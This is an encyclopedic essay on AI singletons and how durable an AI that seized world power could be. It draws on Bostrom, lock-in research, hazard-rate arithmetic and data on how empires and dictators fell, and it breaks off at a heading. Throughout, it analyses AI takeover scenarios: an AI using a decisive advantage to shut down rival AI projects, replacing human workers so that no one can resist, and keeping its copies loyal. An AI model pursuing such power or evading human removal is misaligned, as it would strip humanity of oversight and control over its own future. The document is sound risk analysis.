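# How long an AI singleton could last

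## What an AI singleton is

A singleton is a hypothetical world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level and can stop anything that threatens its rule. In an AI singleton, that agency is an artificial intelligence system, or many copies of one system acting together. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Writers on the risks of advanced AI use it mainly for outcomes in which an AI gets so far ahead that no rival can dislodge it. The definition does not imply that such an order would last for thousands or millions of years.

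### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2002) used the word "singleton" for an arrangement in which there is a single independent agent at the highest level of organization. The word appears in an appendix about evolution in *Existential Risks*, a survey of the ways humanity could lose its future. He worried that when minds run as software and can reproduce almost instantly, those that spend nothing on play or other unproductive pursuits might crowd out the rest. A society could tax the efficient minds to protect the others, but a neighbouring society that didn't would outcompete it. The remedy may therefore work only in a singleton.

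*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) is a short write-up of Bostrom's informal remarks from 2002, published in *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* in 2006. He took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. He writes that such an agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. An order needs both powers to be a singleton. A government that runs everything at home but could lose a war to its neighbour has only the second, while a buried weapon that nobody dares to touch, and that governs nothing, has at most the first.

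The definition is very wide. It could cover a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine powerful enough that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also gives an example with no ruler. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents accept the code and can monitor and enforce compliance, the holdouts have a selfish reason to join, and the code may become universal. If it is also prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across the whole world, the code and its followers together are a singleton.

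A singleton also does not have to run people's lives. Bostrom says it could contain a great variety of agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. It could also be a superintelligent machine that stays almost undetectable and enforces only a few background conditions, such as security. All these orders can solve global coordination problems, such as ending an arms race that every party wants to end. The concept is therefore useful for thinking about humanity's possible futures, but it is less useful for judging how long a singleton could last, because some forms, such as a dictatorship, depend on a ruler who can be lost, while others, such as a moral code, do not.

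The Technically Exists blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) objects to the phrase "any threat". It defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, though perhaps after a delay. If such threats exist, no agency could meet the definition of a singleton taken literally. Bostrom's own earlier paper describes two possible examples. Bostrom wrote that the part of the universe we could ever colonize is finite and its resources will run out, and that a collapse of the physical vacuum, set off in a distant galaxy long ago, could end everything at any moment. It seems fairest to read "threat" as an agent or movement that might take over or break away. The definition then describes an ability the singleton has now and leaves open how long that ability lasts. Some paraphrases add the word "permanently", which makes a long life part of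 the definition. The question of how long a singleton would last then becomes whether one could exist.

### AGI, superintelligence, copies and goals

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is well above that level. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) defines it as an AI system that "vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks", and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it similarly but includes any intellect, not only AI. For a singleton, the leading system's absolute capability matters less than how far it is ahead of everyone else's systems.

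The usual explanation of how that distance could open up is an intelligence explosion, in which an AI that is good at AI research designs a better AI, which designs a still better one more quickly. A small initial lead might then become an enormous one. Bostrom calls a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the holder could use it to shut down every other AI programme by force, which would stop anyone from catching up.

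A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run many copies of it at once, and every copy starts out the same. *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story, imagines 300,000 copies of a model named Agent-4 working at about 50 times human thinking speed, like a company inside the company that built it. The staff say "Agent-4 did this" to mean the whole collective. An AI singleton might well be a single decision-maker made up of many running programs in this way, though the story cannot show that the copies would keep acting as one.

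An AI has a goal, in the sense used here, if its choices push toward a particular outcome across many different situations, whether or not it has feelings. *Superintelligence* also presents Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an agent's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so great intelligence does not ensure humane goals. In an example from his 2002 paper, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. This machine would also be a singleton if nothing could stop it. *Singleton*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people write about AI risk, likewise says that a singleton need not support a civilization and may destroy one upon coming to power.

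An AI singleton differs from a human ruler served by powerful AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes an extreme case in which millions of superintelligent systems help one person seize power. That would be a singleton led by a human, for as long as the systems obeyed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise distinguishes the loss of human control over AI from the more familiar danger of a state or private group using superintelligence to take over the world. The two cases differ in whose decision would stand if the humans and the AI disagreed.

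An AI could become a singleton without a coup. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a slower route, in which firms and other bodies hand AI one decision after another because those that keep slow humans in the loop lose out to those that don't. People might dislike where this leads but never reach a point at which refusing would benefit them.

### Hard cases

An AI that completely controlled Earth would not be a singleton if there were an independent colony on Mars. Bostrom considers a nearly identical case: a world government on Earth is not a singleton if there are independent space colonies or alien civilizations within reach. The Mars colony would be a second agency at the highest level, and it could arm itself or build its own AI without anyone's permission.

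Whether the AI is a singleton here depends on what "independent" means, though. If the AI could disarm the colony whenever it chose but leaves it alone, the colony governs itself by permission and the AI is a singleton over both planets. Bostrom's definition allows this, because the first of his powers is an ability that its owner need not use, and a singleton can contain agents with all sorts of aims. To an observer, this colony might look the same for centuries as one the AI could not disarm, until it tried something the AI would not tolerate.

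Two AIs of equal strength, under a treaty that neither can break, may or may not form a singleton, depending on what the treaty covers. If it only draws a border and forbids attack, they have a durable peace but not a singleton, because there are still two decision-makers at the top, which may give conflicting answers to a problem the treaty did not foresee. If the treaty also settles how the pair will decide everything important, and enforces the result, it resembles Bostrom's moral code and counts as a singleton for the same reason. The supreme agency would then be the joint arrangement, not either AI alone. According to the wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, humanity forms a singleton when it behaves "roughly like a coherent agent".

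*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from AI Futures Project, describes a Chinese AI and an American AI that form a new, interdependent entity from hundreds of thousands of copies of both, so that neither can defect. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy imagines a treaty enforced by an AI named Consensus-1, which has its own robotic police force. The merger is the clearer example of a singleton, provided it holds, because only one decision-maker remains. The treaty is less clear because Consensus-1 might be able to overrule both parties on any matter, or only to punish certain breaches. In either case, the most important condition is that the arrangement be unbreakable. If one party could break the treaty and might someday accept the consequences of doing so, the arrangement is a balance of power rather than a singleton, even if both parties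 comply in the meantime.

In the last case, identical copies of one AI each rule their own region of space and can never communicate with one another. Bostrom says that many singletons could exist at once if they were so far apart that nothing done in one place could ever affect another. The copies are therefore separate singletons rather than parts of one.

This conflicts somewhat with another of Bostrom's examples. He says that if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same values, those values and the cultures holding them would together be an "agency" in his broad sense. Identical copies surely share their values too, so by that reasoning they should also be one agency. Bostrom does not discuss this case, but the two powers suggest why they are not. If one copy went wrong, the others could neither learn of it nor do anything about it, so their common goals give them no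 control over the whole. On this reading, shared values make an agency only where the parties can act on one another. Copies that can exchange messages, but only after a delay of many years, are an intermediate case for which the definition gives no clear answer.

### Forming, being good and lasting

Discussions of singletons often fail to separate three claims that each need their own support. One is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, which Bostrom calls the singleton hypothesis. He considers it an open question but thinks it more likely true than not. His main evidence is a long historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. This seems to be weak evidence for the final step to a singleton, because pressure from rivals presumably contributed to many of the earlier mergers, and a world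 order has no outside rival. He also lists surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI as technologies that make a singleton easier to form, and cryptography as one that makes some kinds harder.

The case from AI is more direct. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that even if several projects build transformative AI at the same time, small differences in intelligence would compound through added computing power and self-improvement until one system may dominate the others. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's further argument that much of what keeps human powers from pressing a decisive advantage would not restrain an artificial system. Humans, for example, dislike staking all they have on an even chance of doubling it. One counterargument is that innovation is spread over many projects, and another is that intelligence may be a bundle of separate skills with no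 single place at which to improve it. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) objects to picturing superintelligence as a single agent and proposes that researchers think about teams and institutions of AI agents. That objection is fair, but it weakens the singleton hypothesis less than it weakens the picture of a single agent, because a well-coordinated institution of AI agents could itself be a singleton.

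Bostrom says a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could prevent ruinous arms races, or a race to colonize space that uses up resources everyone might have shared. A bad one would ruin the whole civilization, because no healthier society would exist outside it to overtake it or serve as an example.

The third claim is that a singleton would last. Bostrom makes it cautiously, writing that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop in a way that lets it effectively prevent internal challenges from emerging. This condition concerns rebels and breakaway factions, which in an AI singleton could include its own copies as well as any humans still living under it. It doesn't cover accidents or gradual change in the singleton's goals. LessWrong's entry says that a singleton "would provide strong stability",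 which omits both the "might" and the condition.

Whether an AI takeover would be permanent depends on the third claim. *Existential Risks* divides global disasters into endurable ones, from which humanity could eventually recover, and terminal ones, which annihilate it or permanently cripple its potential. Bostrom counts a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade as endurable, though horrible, because it ends. An AI that seized power, kept humans alive under its rule and fell apart after 300 years would also be endurable. If the same AI ruled for as long as people existed, the disaster would be terminal. A takeover that kills everyone is terminal for humanity however long the AI lasts afterwards, but the AI's lifespan still determines whether anything else ever gets to use the part of the universe it occupies.

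Some of those who rely on the claim of stability admit that their case for it is thin. The Cold Takes blog essay *Weak point in "most important century"* discusses the idea that transformative AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, so that events this century might shape life for that long. The essay counts this idea among the weakest points of its author's own argument and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

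*What is lock in* attributes to the physicist Jess Riedel the following definition: if there is an AGI singleton, and its values do not change over time, then those values are locked in. An AI could meet one of these conditions without the other. It might rule for a million years while its goals changed greatly. Humans would then never regain their independence, and nobody could have told them at the start what kind of rule they would live under.

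## What it means for such an order to be stable

An AI singleton has several parts that can last for different lengths of time, including the monopoly of power, the agency that holds it, the agency's goals, and the institutions through which it rules. An AI that keeps power while its goals change may therefore count as stable or unstable, depending on which part is supposed to last.

### Four things that can last

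A monopoly of power lasts as long as someone rules without a rival, even if the ruler changes. If one of the AI's deputies overthrew it and took over its armies and data centres, the world would still be a singleton, with a new ruler and perhaps new goals. A ruler might also choose to cede power, a possibility the philosopher William MacAskill raises for a world dictator in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

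A singleton's goals can outlast its monopoly. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers a civilization that settles galaxies too far apart to exchange messages. Each settlement could keep the original goals indefinitely but would be a separate singleton, like the isolated copies in Bostrom's case.

Institutions can outlast the people who made them. MacAskill credits the founders of the United States with preserving some of their liberal values for over 250 years by writing them into a constitution. The constitution survives, along with a modified version of those values. But an institution could also outlast the values it was meant to preserve. An AI court might still meet and cite the same charter long after its judges' values had changed.

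MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of any individual or regime. That seems right for judging how good the far future will be, but people living under a hostile AI would care more immediately about whether its monopoly lasts.

### Definitions of stability and lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. They define this probability as the forecast of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilizations like ours but still can't predict things like the weather. When they say an institution is "50% likely to be very stable", they mean that they can't tell whether such an observer would expect it to last. They also allow for an order that is stable against some things and not others, such as one that might resist every coup but change course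 whenever its citizens vote to.

They define lock-in as an event before which there is notable uncertainty about how some feature will turn out in the long run, and after which far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial chance. Human extinction is one of their examples. In another, independent groups of colonists leave in different directions, which makes global coordination permanently infeasible and so locks in the absence of a singleton.

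That example does not fit the narrower definition in Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021), which requires a singleton with unchanging values. Riedel's definition suits an AI singleton well, but it gives no time span and does not cover any other way the future could become fixed.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) says lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilization's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues object that this definition requires knowing who has which options, which is hard to determine when somebody has designed the rulers to dislike certain changes. For example, if an AI could free its subjects but will never want to, it is unclear whether change is "almost impossible". MacAskill has a similar objection to any definition based on being unable to escape, since he regards rulers who could change society but never will as a central case of lock-in.

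MacAskill also objects to defining lock-in as a state that persists with high probability. If the state is described loosely, nearly everything counts as lock-in, but a strict description excludes a society that predictably swings between boom and bust, even though its range of possible futures is narrow. The definition can also miss turning points. For example, whether the United States or China came to dominate the world might matter for the rest of history even if the winner's system of government later changed completely.

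He considers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best available, but notes that it sets no threshold for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction in it, so he prefers the term persistent path-dependence. An effect qualifies if it could easily not have occurred, is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is expected to be. He expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges another weakness in its definition, which doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled views of people who have thought for a long time and remain open to changing their minds.

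Path-dependence is less useful than stability for thinking about how long a singleton could last. An AI that ruled for 300 years, exterminated humanity and then collapsed would have had extremely persistent effects, but its rule would not have been stable. An order could also be very stable without being path-dependent, if it was bound to arise whatever anyone did.

### The arithmetic of surviving

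The hazard rate is the chance per year that an order that has survived so far will end. If it is a constant h, the probability of surviving for T years is e^(-hT). An order with an annual hazard rate of 1% has an even chance of lasting 69 years, and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a thousand. Longer spans require hazard rates far lower than people are used to estimating.

| Time span | Annual hazard that gives an even chance | Annual hazard that gives a 99% chance |
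|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 7 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million years | 7 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 billion years | 7 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 billion |
| 1 trillion years | 7 in 10 trillion | 1 in 100 trillion |

The risks from separate causes add up, so the largest one largely determines how long the order lasts. Suppose that each year an AI's stored goals have a one in a trillion chance of being corrupted, and its deputies have a one in 100,000 chance of revolting successfully. The order then has an even chance of lasting about 69,000 years, and making the storage a thousand times safer would barely change that figure.

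Even a small annual risk can be too high for an order to be likely to last a million years. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance this century of ending humanity or permanently destroying its civilization. At a constant rate, this is one in a million per year, which is slightly too high for an even chance of lasting a million years. Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilization to be much safer, mainly because it would not starve if dust blocked the sun for a few years.

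### Lock-in escape velocity

A new ruler could turn a short period of security into an indefinite one by extending it in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably hold power for 10 years. They use that time to make it very likely that they can stay in power for another 20, then use those 20 years to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Finnveden and colleagues described an earlier form of the idea, in which a dominant power first secures a few decades of stability and later a few centuries. At the start, the ruler doesn't have to make the whole effort, possess all the technology, or even know what it wants to make permanent. Lock-in might then have no particular date. MacAskill adds that the point of no return could come well before anyone can build a lasting order.

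MacAskill gives no figure for "very likely". If each period has a 1% chance of failure, and the periods last 10, 20, 40 years and so on, the order has an 84% chance (0.99^17) of surviving 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years. It has a 74% chance of surviving 30 periods, or about 10.7 billion years. If the risk instead stayed at the first period's rate, about 0.1% per year, the order would almost certainly fail within 10,000 years.

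A 1% chance of failure in every period is a demanding assumption. The last of the 30 periods is more than 5 billion years long, so a 1% chance of failure in it means an annual hazard of about 2 in a trillion. To keep the chance at 1%, the ruler must halve the annual hazard each time the period doubles, a total reduction by a factor of more than 500 million since the first decade. If the chance of failure in each period is 5% instead, the chance of surviving all 30 falls to 21%, and at 10% it falls to 4%.

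Some dangers may be impossible for any ruler to reduce below a certain level. Adding a fixed hazard of one in a billion per year, perhaps from a physical catastrophe that nobody can prevent, makes almost no difference over the first million years. Over the full 10.7 billion years, it reduces the chance of survival from 74% to about 1 in 60,000.

A ruler with a fixed 1% risk of failure per period never reaches escape velocity in the literal sense, because its chance of survival keeps falling toward zero, though very slowly. To escape, the risk must shrink fast enough that its sum over all periods stays finite. If the chance of failure were 1% in the first period, 0.5% in the second, and kept halving after that, the order would have about a 98% chance of never failing. This requires that the risk have no minimum above zero. The ruler must also want to continue throughout, because it could end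 the order by changing its mind, even without an enemy.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

Rulers can only work on dangers they recognise. Suppose somebody studies every known danger and calculates a 99.99% chance that an order will last a million years. If there is a 10% chance that the study missed something with a one in 10,000 chance of ending the order each year, the real chance is about 90%, because an order with this flaw would almost certainly fail within a million years. Further work on the known dangers can't raise that figure much. Someone would have to find the missing cause or show that there isn't one.

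A long record of survival is only limited evidence that an order is stable. An order with an annual hazard of 3 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of lasting a thousand years, so surviving that long is strong evidence only against hazards above roughly that level. Ruling out a hazard of 7 in 10 million to the same standard would take more than 4 million years. An AI could gather evidence faster by testing many copies of itself in simulations, but it would learn only about failures that a simulation can reproduce.

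The failure rate among a group of orders can also decline without any of them becoming safer. If a thousand orders began with different constant hazards, the fragile ones would tend to fall first, leaving a group with a lower failure rate. An order's age alone therefore can't show that it is approaching escape velocity, which would require evidence that it had removed causes of failure.

### The argument that lock-in is possible

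Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years. Such an institution would have to preserve the goal, carry it out loyally, and defend itself.

The institution could preserve the goal by storing whole minds, not just texts. We can't find out what the Bible's writers would think about a moral problem created by a new technology, because their texts record too little of their views. An AI that had studied a goal in detail could answer such questions whenever someone restarted it. Digital error correction and copies in many places would protect the AI from damage.

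Carrying out the goal requires AI systems that actually pursue it and don't drift from it as they learn. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for advanced AI, but Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. Systems of about human ability would be enough, and their goals would only have to be close to the intended ones. The institution could also use slow and expensive methods, because it could forbid anyone else from running faster, less reliable systems. To guard against drift, it could restart unchanged copies of the original AI to check the others.

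The argument about defence begins with an institution that already has "uncontested military and economic dominance". It could run loyal AI systems that far outnumbered its human subjects, and could watch anyone who might be dangerous. At a minimum, it would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a comparable power, or leaving to settle unclaimed parts of space. The exceptions to this argument are alien civilizations, the eventual end of usable resources, and physical events that disrupt the whole universe.

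Finnveden and colleagues claim only that all this is feasible for an institution that most of the world's major powers agree to create. They explicitly leave aside whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. Their points about preservation and defence probably still apply in that case, since they don't depend on whose goals the order serves. Their argument about loyal execution is harder to apply. Human founders could spend decades testing the system before giving it power, but an AI that seized power would start with whatever goals its training had produced, which might be too tangled for it to describe. It would then have to solve the alignment problem for its successors, though it might postpone this by using only exact copies of itself.

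They say that preservation and defence "seem solid", but they are somewhat less sure of execution, because they have no argument that identifies and excludes every possible source of drift. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilization could last that long by stagnating completely. Over billions or trillions of years, they add the problems of alien civilizations, space travel and unforeseen physical events. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. Both estimates are about whether such a society is possible, and the chance that a particular AI singleton would last that long could be much lower.

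Their confidence about millions of years is in some tension with their hopes for billions. Stagnation protects goals because nothing new happens to test them. But, as they acknowledge, a civilization that stopped developing technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

### Doubts about the argument

In a Cold Takes essay that counts lock-in among the weak points of his own case, Holden Karnofsky lists several reasons why past rulers could not keep their societies from changing. Rulers died, new generations replaced old ones, governments could not see everything that went on, and natural events upset their plans. Many governments also wanted to improve things, not keep them as they were. He thinks advanced technology might remove all of these obstacles but not necessarily competition between societies. He therefore sees three possible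 long-run futures: governments might lock in whatever they like, competition might predictably fill the galaxy with the most hard-working and aggressive beings, or the future might stay open. Because a singleton has no rivals within its reach, his doubt about competition mainly concerns whether a singleton would form and whether it would later meet outsiders.

Karnofsky also argues that societies that reject lock-in keep getting new chances to adopt it, while a society that wants it could establish it indefinitely within a few years. This is a reason to expect lock-in only if lock-in is much harder to leave than to enter. If the annual chances of entering and leaving were equal, the world would be locked in half the time in the long run. The argument therefore depends on lock-in lasting and can't be used to show that it does.

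Goldstein and Salib reply in the more recent *Liberalism Forever* (2026), which defends markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a dominant institution, which they call a strong assumption because no entity has ever held such a position. They think lock-in depends mainly on whether and how a dominant institution could emerge, rather than on technical questions. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent one from emerging. They also doubt that groups in a democracy would want a permanent bargain enforced by AI, since contracts and legislation already let them make commitments of various strengths, and they point out that Karnofsky's list of factors omits institutions.

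This is a good objection to assuming that a singleton will form. It is weaker against the claim that one would last, because Finnveden and colleagues' argument about defence starts from the point where dominance has been achieved. Still, there is no precedent for such an order, so nobody has observed how one fails, and the list of causes may well be incomplete. Goldstein and Salib also argue that the AI agents that keep a government in power may have goals of their own, which would bring them into the same kinds of conflict with their leaders that human supporters have always had. An AI at the top of a singleton could face this problem with the systems that work for it, unless they are as loyal as the argument for stability requires.

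## Why states and empires broke up, and which causes would remain

Most states and empires lasted a few centuries at most. An AI singleton would be another large political order, so this record is an obvious reason to doubt that it could last a million years. Those who think lock-in is possible reply that past orders ended for reasons that would not apply to an AI. This reply is easier to judge if we know how fast past orders failed and which causes of failure an AI singleton would still face.

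### How long states and empires lasted

Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Their lifespans roughly fit an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. Lifespans follow this pattern when the hazard rate is constant, so that an empire in its 200th year is no more likely to fall than one in its 20th. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) studied 168 empires from the last five thousand years. Their lifespans had a mean of 298 years and a median of 210, and an exponential curve again fit well.

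*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk that a state would end rose for about its first two centuries and then stayed roughly level. This pattern appeared in both of the study's samples, 324 states from the MOROS database and 291 polities from the Seshat database, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). Possible reasons include environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality, and institutions that extract wealth from the population. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other catastrophes are often just triggers, and that a society's internal dynamics determine whether they bring it down. For example, the Pueblo societies of what is now the southwestern United States had crises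 around the years 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and each recovery was slower than the last.

Larger states do not seem to have lasted longer. *Cliopatria*, a database of political entities since 3400 BCE, includes nearly 700 that reached at least 100,000 square kilometres and survived at least 50 years. Most of them, including the largest, lasted only a few centuries.

### Whether states become more fragile with age

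The evidence for a constant hazard rate is weaker than it looks. Two other distributions, the gamma and the log-normal, fit Arbesman's data better than the exponential, which he preferred because it has only one parameter. A gamma distribution can describe a hazard rate that rises and then levels off, so his data on 41 empires do not rule out the pattern that Scheffer and colleagues found. Ciliberti's statistical test was lenient, because he estimated the curve from the same data he tested it on, and he notes that passing the test does not prove the distribution is exponential. But there is also some evidence against Scheffer and colleagues, because Harper's *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* found a constant hazard rate in data compiled by Luke Kemp, one of their coauthors.

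The results also depend on what counts as a state and what counts as its end. An entry in Kemp's (2024) *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* may end with a total collapse, but also with Rome's change from republic to empire or a coup that gave China a new dynasty. Kemp left out Elam and the Venetian Empire because it was unclear whether they qualified as states or when they began and ended, while Ciliberti counts Elam and the Republic of Venice among his five longest-lived empires. Few states last a thousand years, so these choices can noticeably change the apparent risk that an old state will end.

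Some states are sturdier than others, which by itself should make the average risk fall with age as the fragile ones drop out. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lifespans followed a power law, which implies that risk does fall with age, but this is a small sample from one country. Larger samples show a constant or rising risk, which is some reason to think that individual states become more fragile as they age.

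### What the record implies for an AI singleton

Arbesman's mean implies an annual hazard of about 0.46%, which gives an empire about a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. Ciliberti's mean gives it about a 3.5% chance. The chance of lasting a million years is practically zero with either figure. To have an even chance of lasting that long, an AI singleton would need an annual hazard of about 7 in 10 million, which is roughly 5,000 to 7,000 times lower than an average empire's.

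The disagreement over ageing hardly affects this calculation. If Scheffer and colleagues are right, a new AI singleton might be unusually safe for its first several decades, but the risk would later settle at a level that makes lasting a million years just as unlikely. Their finding matters more for lock-in escape velocity, which requires the risk to keep falling. Apart from the Chinese dynasties, these data show little sign that states became safer as they gained experience of ruling.

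An AI singleton would also need to remove rare causes of collapse, not only the most common ones. If it removed 99% of an average empire's risk, the expected lifespan would rise from about 300 years to about 30,000. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need to remove about 99.98%. A cause that accounts for one collapse in a thousand would therefore matter a great deal to a singleton, but it might not appear in a sample of 168 empires.

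These numbers come only from states and empires that had neighbours, because there has never been a world government. The closest evidence may be *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a computer simulation of agrarian states in the Old World. In it, 30% of states collapsed from internal causes and growing rivals annexed the rest. The larger a state became, the fewer rivals could invade it, and all of the largest empires collapsed from within. This result follows from the simulation's assumptions about how agrarian societies work, so it is weak evidence about AI. It does show that a state can escape conquest without lasting much longer, if something else would soon destroy it.

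### Rulers fall more often than the orders they rule

A political order can last much longer than its rulers. Haywood found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors between 221 BCE and 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years, but the imperial office lasted over two thousand years. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 Roman emperors died violently, yet their empire was among the longest-lived. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) found in *Autocratic Breakdown* that treating every change of leader as a change of regime underestimates the stability of modern autocracies by about 50%.

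This distinction matters for an AI singleton because its ruler and its order may be almost the same thing. The Chinese empire could replace a bad emperor and keep its officials, laws and ceremonies. If an AI that runs everything directly loses power, there may be nothing comparable left to maintain the order. But unlike an emperor, the AI could keep backups of itself.

The best data on how rulers fall come from Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*. He counted authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. The cause was clear for 303 of them:

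| How they lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The insiders were members of the dictator's inner circle, the government or the security forces. If they had all been perfectly loyal, and the other risks had stayed the same, the rate of forced removal would have fallen by only about two-thirds.

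The proportions also change over time. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* reports that coups have removed a smaller share of autocrats since the Cold War, while the danger from revolts has grown. One reason is that military regimes, where leaders change mainly through coups, fell from 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 to less than 10% by the time of the essay. A list of causes from human dictatorships may therefore be a poor guide to how common each cause would be under a ruler as different as an AI.

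### Conquest and foreign example

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. An AI singleton would have no outside enemy unless it met aliens or distant colonies became independent.

Foreign countries can also weaken a regime without attacking it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world order would have no neighbours, though its subjects could still read history or imagine alternatives. Whether an AI's officials would be open to such persuasion depends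 on how firmly they hold their goals.

### Succession

Caplan thinks succession is the main obstacle to a lasting totalitarian regime. When a founder dies, the next leader may not share his aims. A regime could try to shield future leaders from foreign ideas, but Caplan writes in a post on Econlib (2005) that it would then risk falling dangerously behind its rivals. He therefore sees great danger both in technology that solves the problem of succession and in movement toward world government, which would leave no rivals to fall behind.

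Ageing seems to matter much less, according to an analysis by Anders Sandberg that Finnveden and colleagues report. Eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, because most dictators lose power for other reasons before they grow old.

These claims are compatible because Sandberg's figure is about how long individuals rule, while Caplan writes about how ideology changes after a ruler is gone. The figure also assumes that the other dangers to a ruler remain. Svolik notes that a few dictators gain so much power over their allies that the allies can no longer threaten them. Stalin was one, and a stroke ended his rule. For a ruler who had already dealt with coups, revolts and foreign armies, ageing would be one of the few limits left, and removing it could add far more than four years.

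An AI would not age, and copies in many places could protect it from accidents and assassins, so it would not face the succession problem that a human ruler's death creates. It might still have to hand power to a successor whenever it replaced itself with a better model, and the new model might have different goals. It could avoid this by never upgrading, if it could stay in power without improving.

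Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork (quoted in Econlib, 2008). At the average hazard rates of past empires, such a government would have only a 1% to 3.5% chance of lasting a thousand years, even if it were certain to emerge. He must therefore think that a totalitarian world government would be considerably more durable than an ordinary empire, even with human rulers.

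### Defection by soldiers and officials

Dictators rarely control enough resources to rule alone, so they need allies. Svolik argues that this makes their position inherently dangerous, because no independent authority can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, and either side may resort to violence. The allies can stop him from taking more power only by threatening to replace him. Regular committees with formal rules can help by making it easier for everyone to see whether he is keeping the bargain.

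Popular uprisings often depend on insiders too. In December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally of about 100,000 people, who turned against him. He ordered the security forces to disperse them, but as protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force. He was arrested within three days.

Automated enforcement could remove a regime's dependence on soldiers and officials. A rebellion can succeed because the regime's essential supporters join it or allow it, or despite their consistent opposition. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI would prevent both kinds. If AI systems that shared the regime's goal did all the work needed to keep it in power, no soldier or official could bring it down by changing sides. A rebellion without inside help would then have to defeat, by force, loyal AI systems that far outnumbered the rebels and could watch them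 cheaply.

This argument seems right for a regime that already has uncontested dominance. An AI that had seized the government but still needed people to run power stations, mines and chip factories would not yet have that dominance, because its workers could strike or sabotage the equipment. It would first need full automation, and the period before that might be humans' best chance to remove it.

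The argument also depends on the AI systems being loyal. Goldstein and Salib doubt this, and if they are right, those systems become the new inner circle and most of Svolik's problem returns. Unlike a dictator, the top AI might be able to test its subordinates in simulations or examine their reasoning directly, which would make conspiracies harder to hide. But there would still be no authority above it to settle a serious dispute. Whether copies and other subordinates would stay loyal may be the most important question for this part of the case.

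### Revolt by the population

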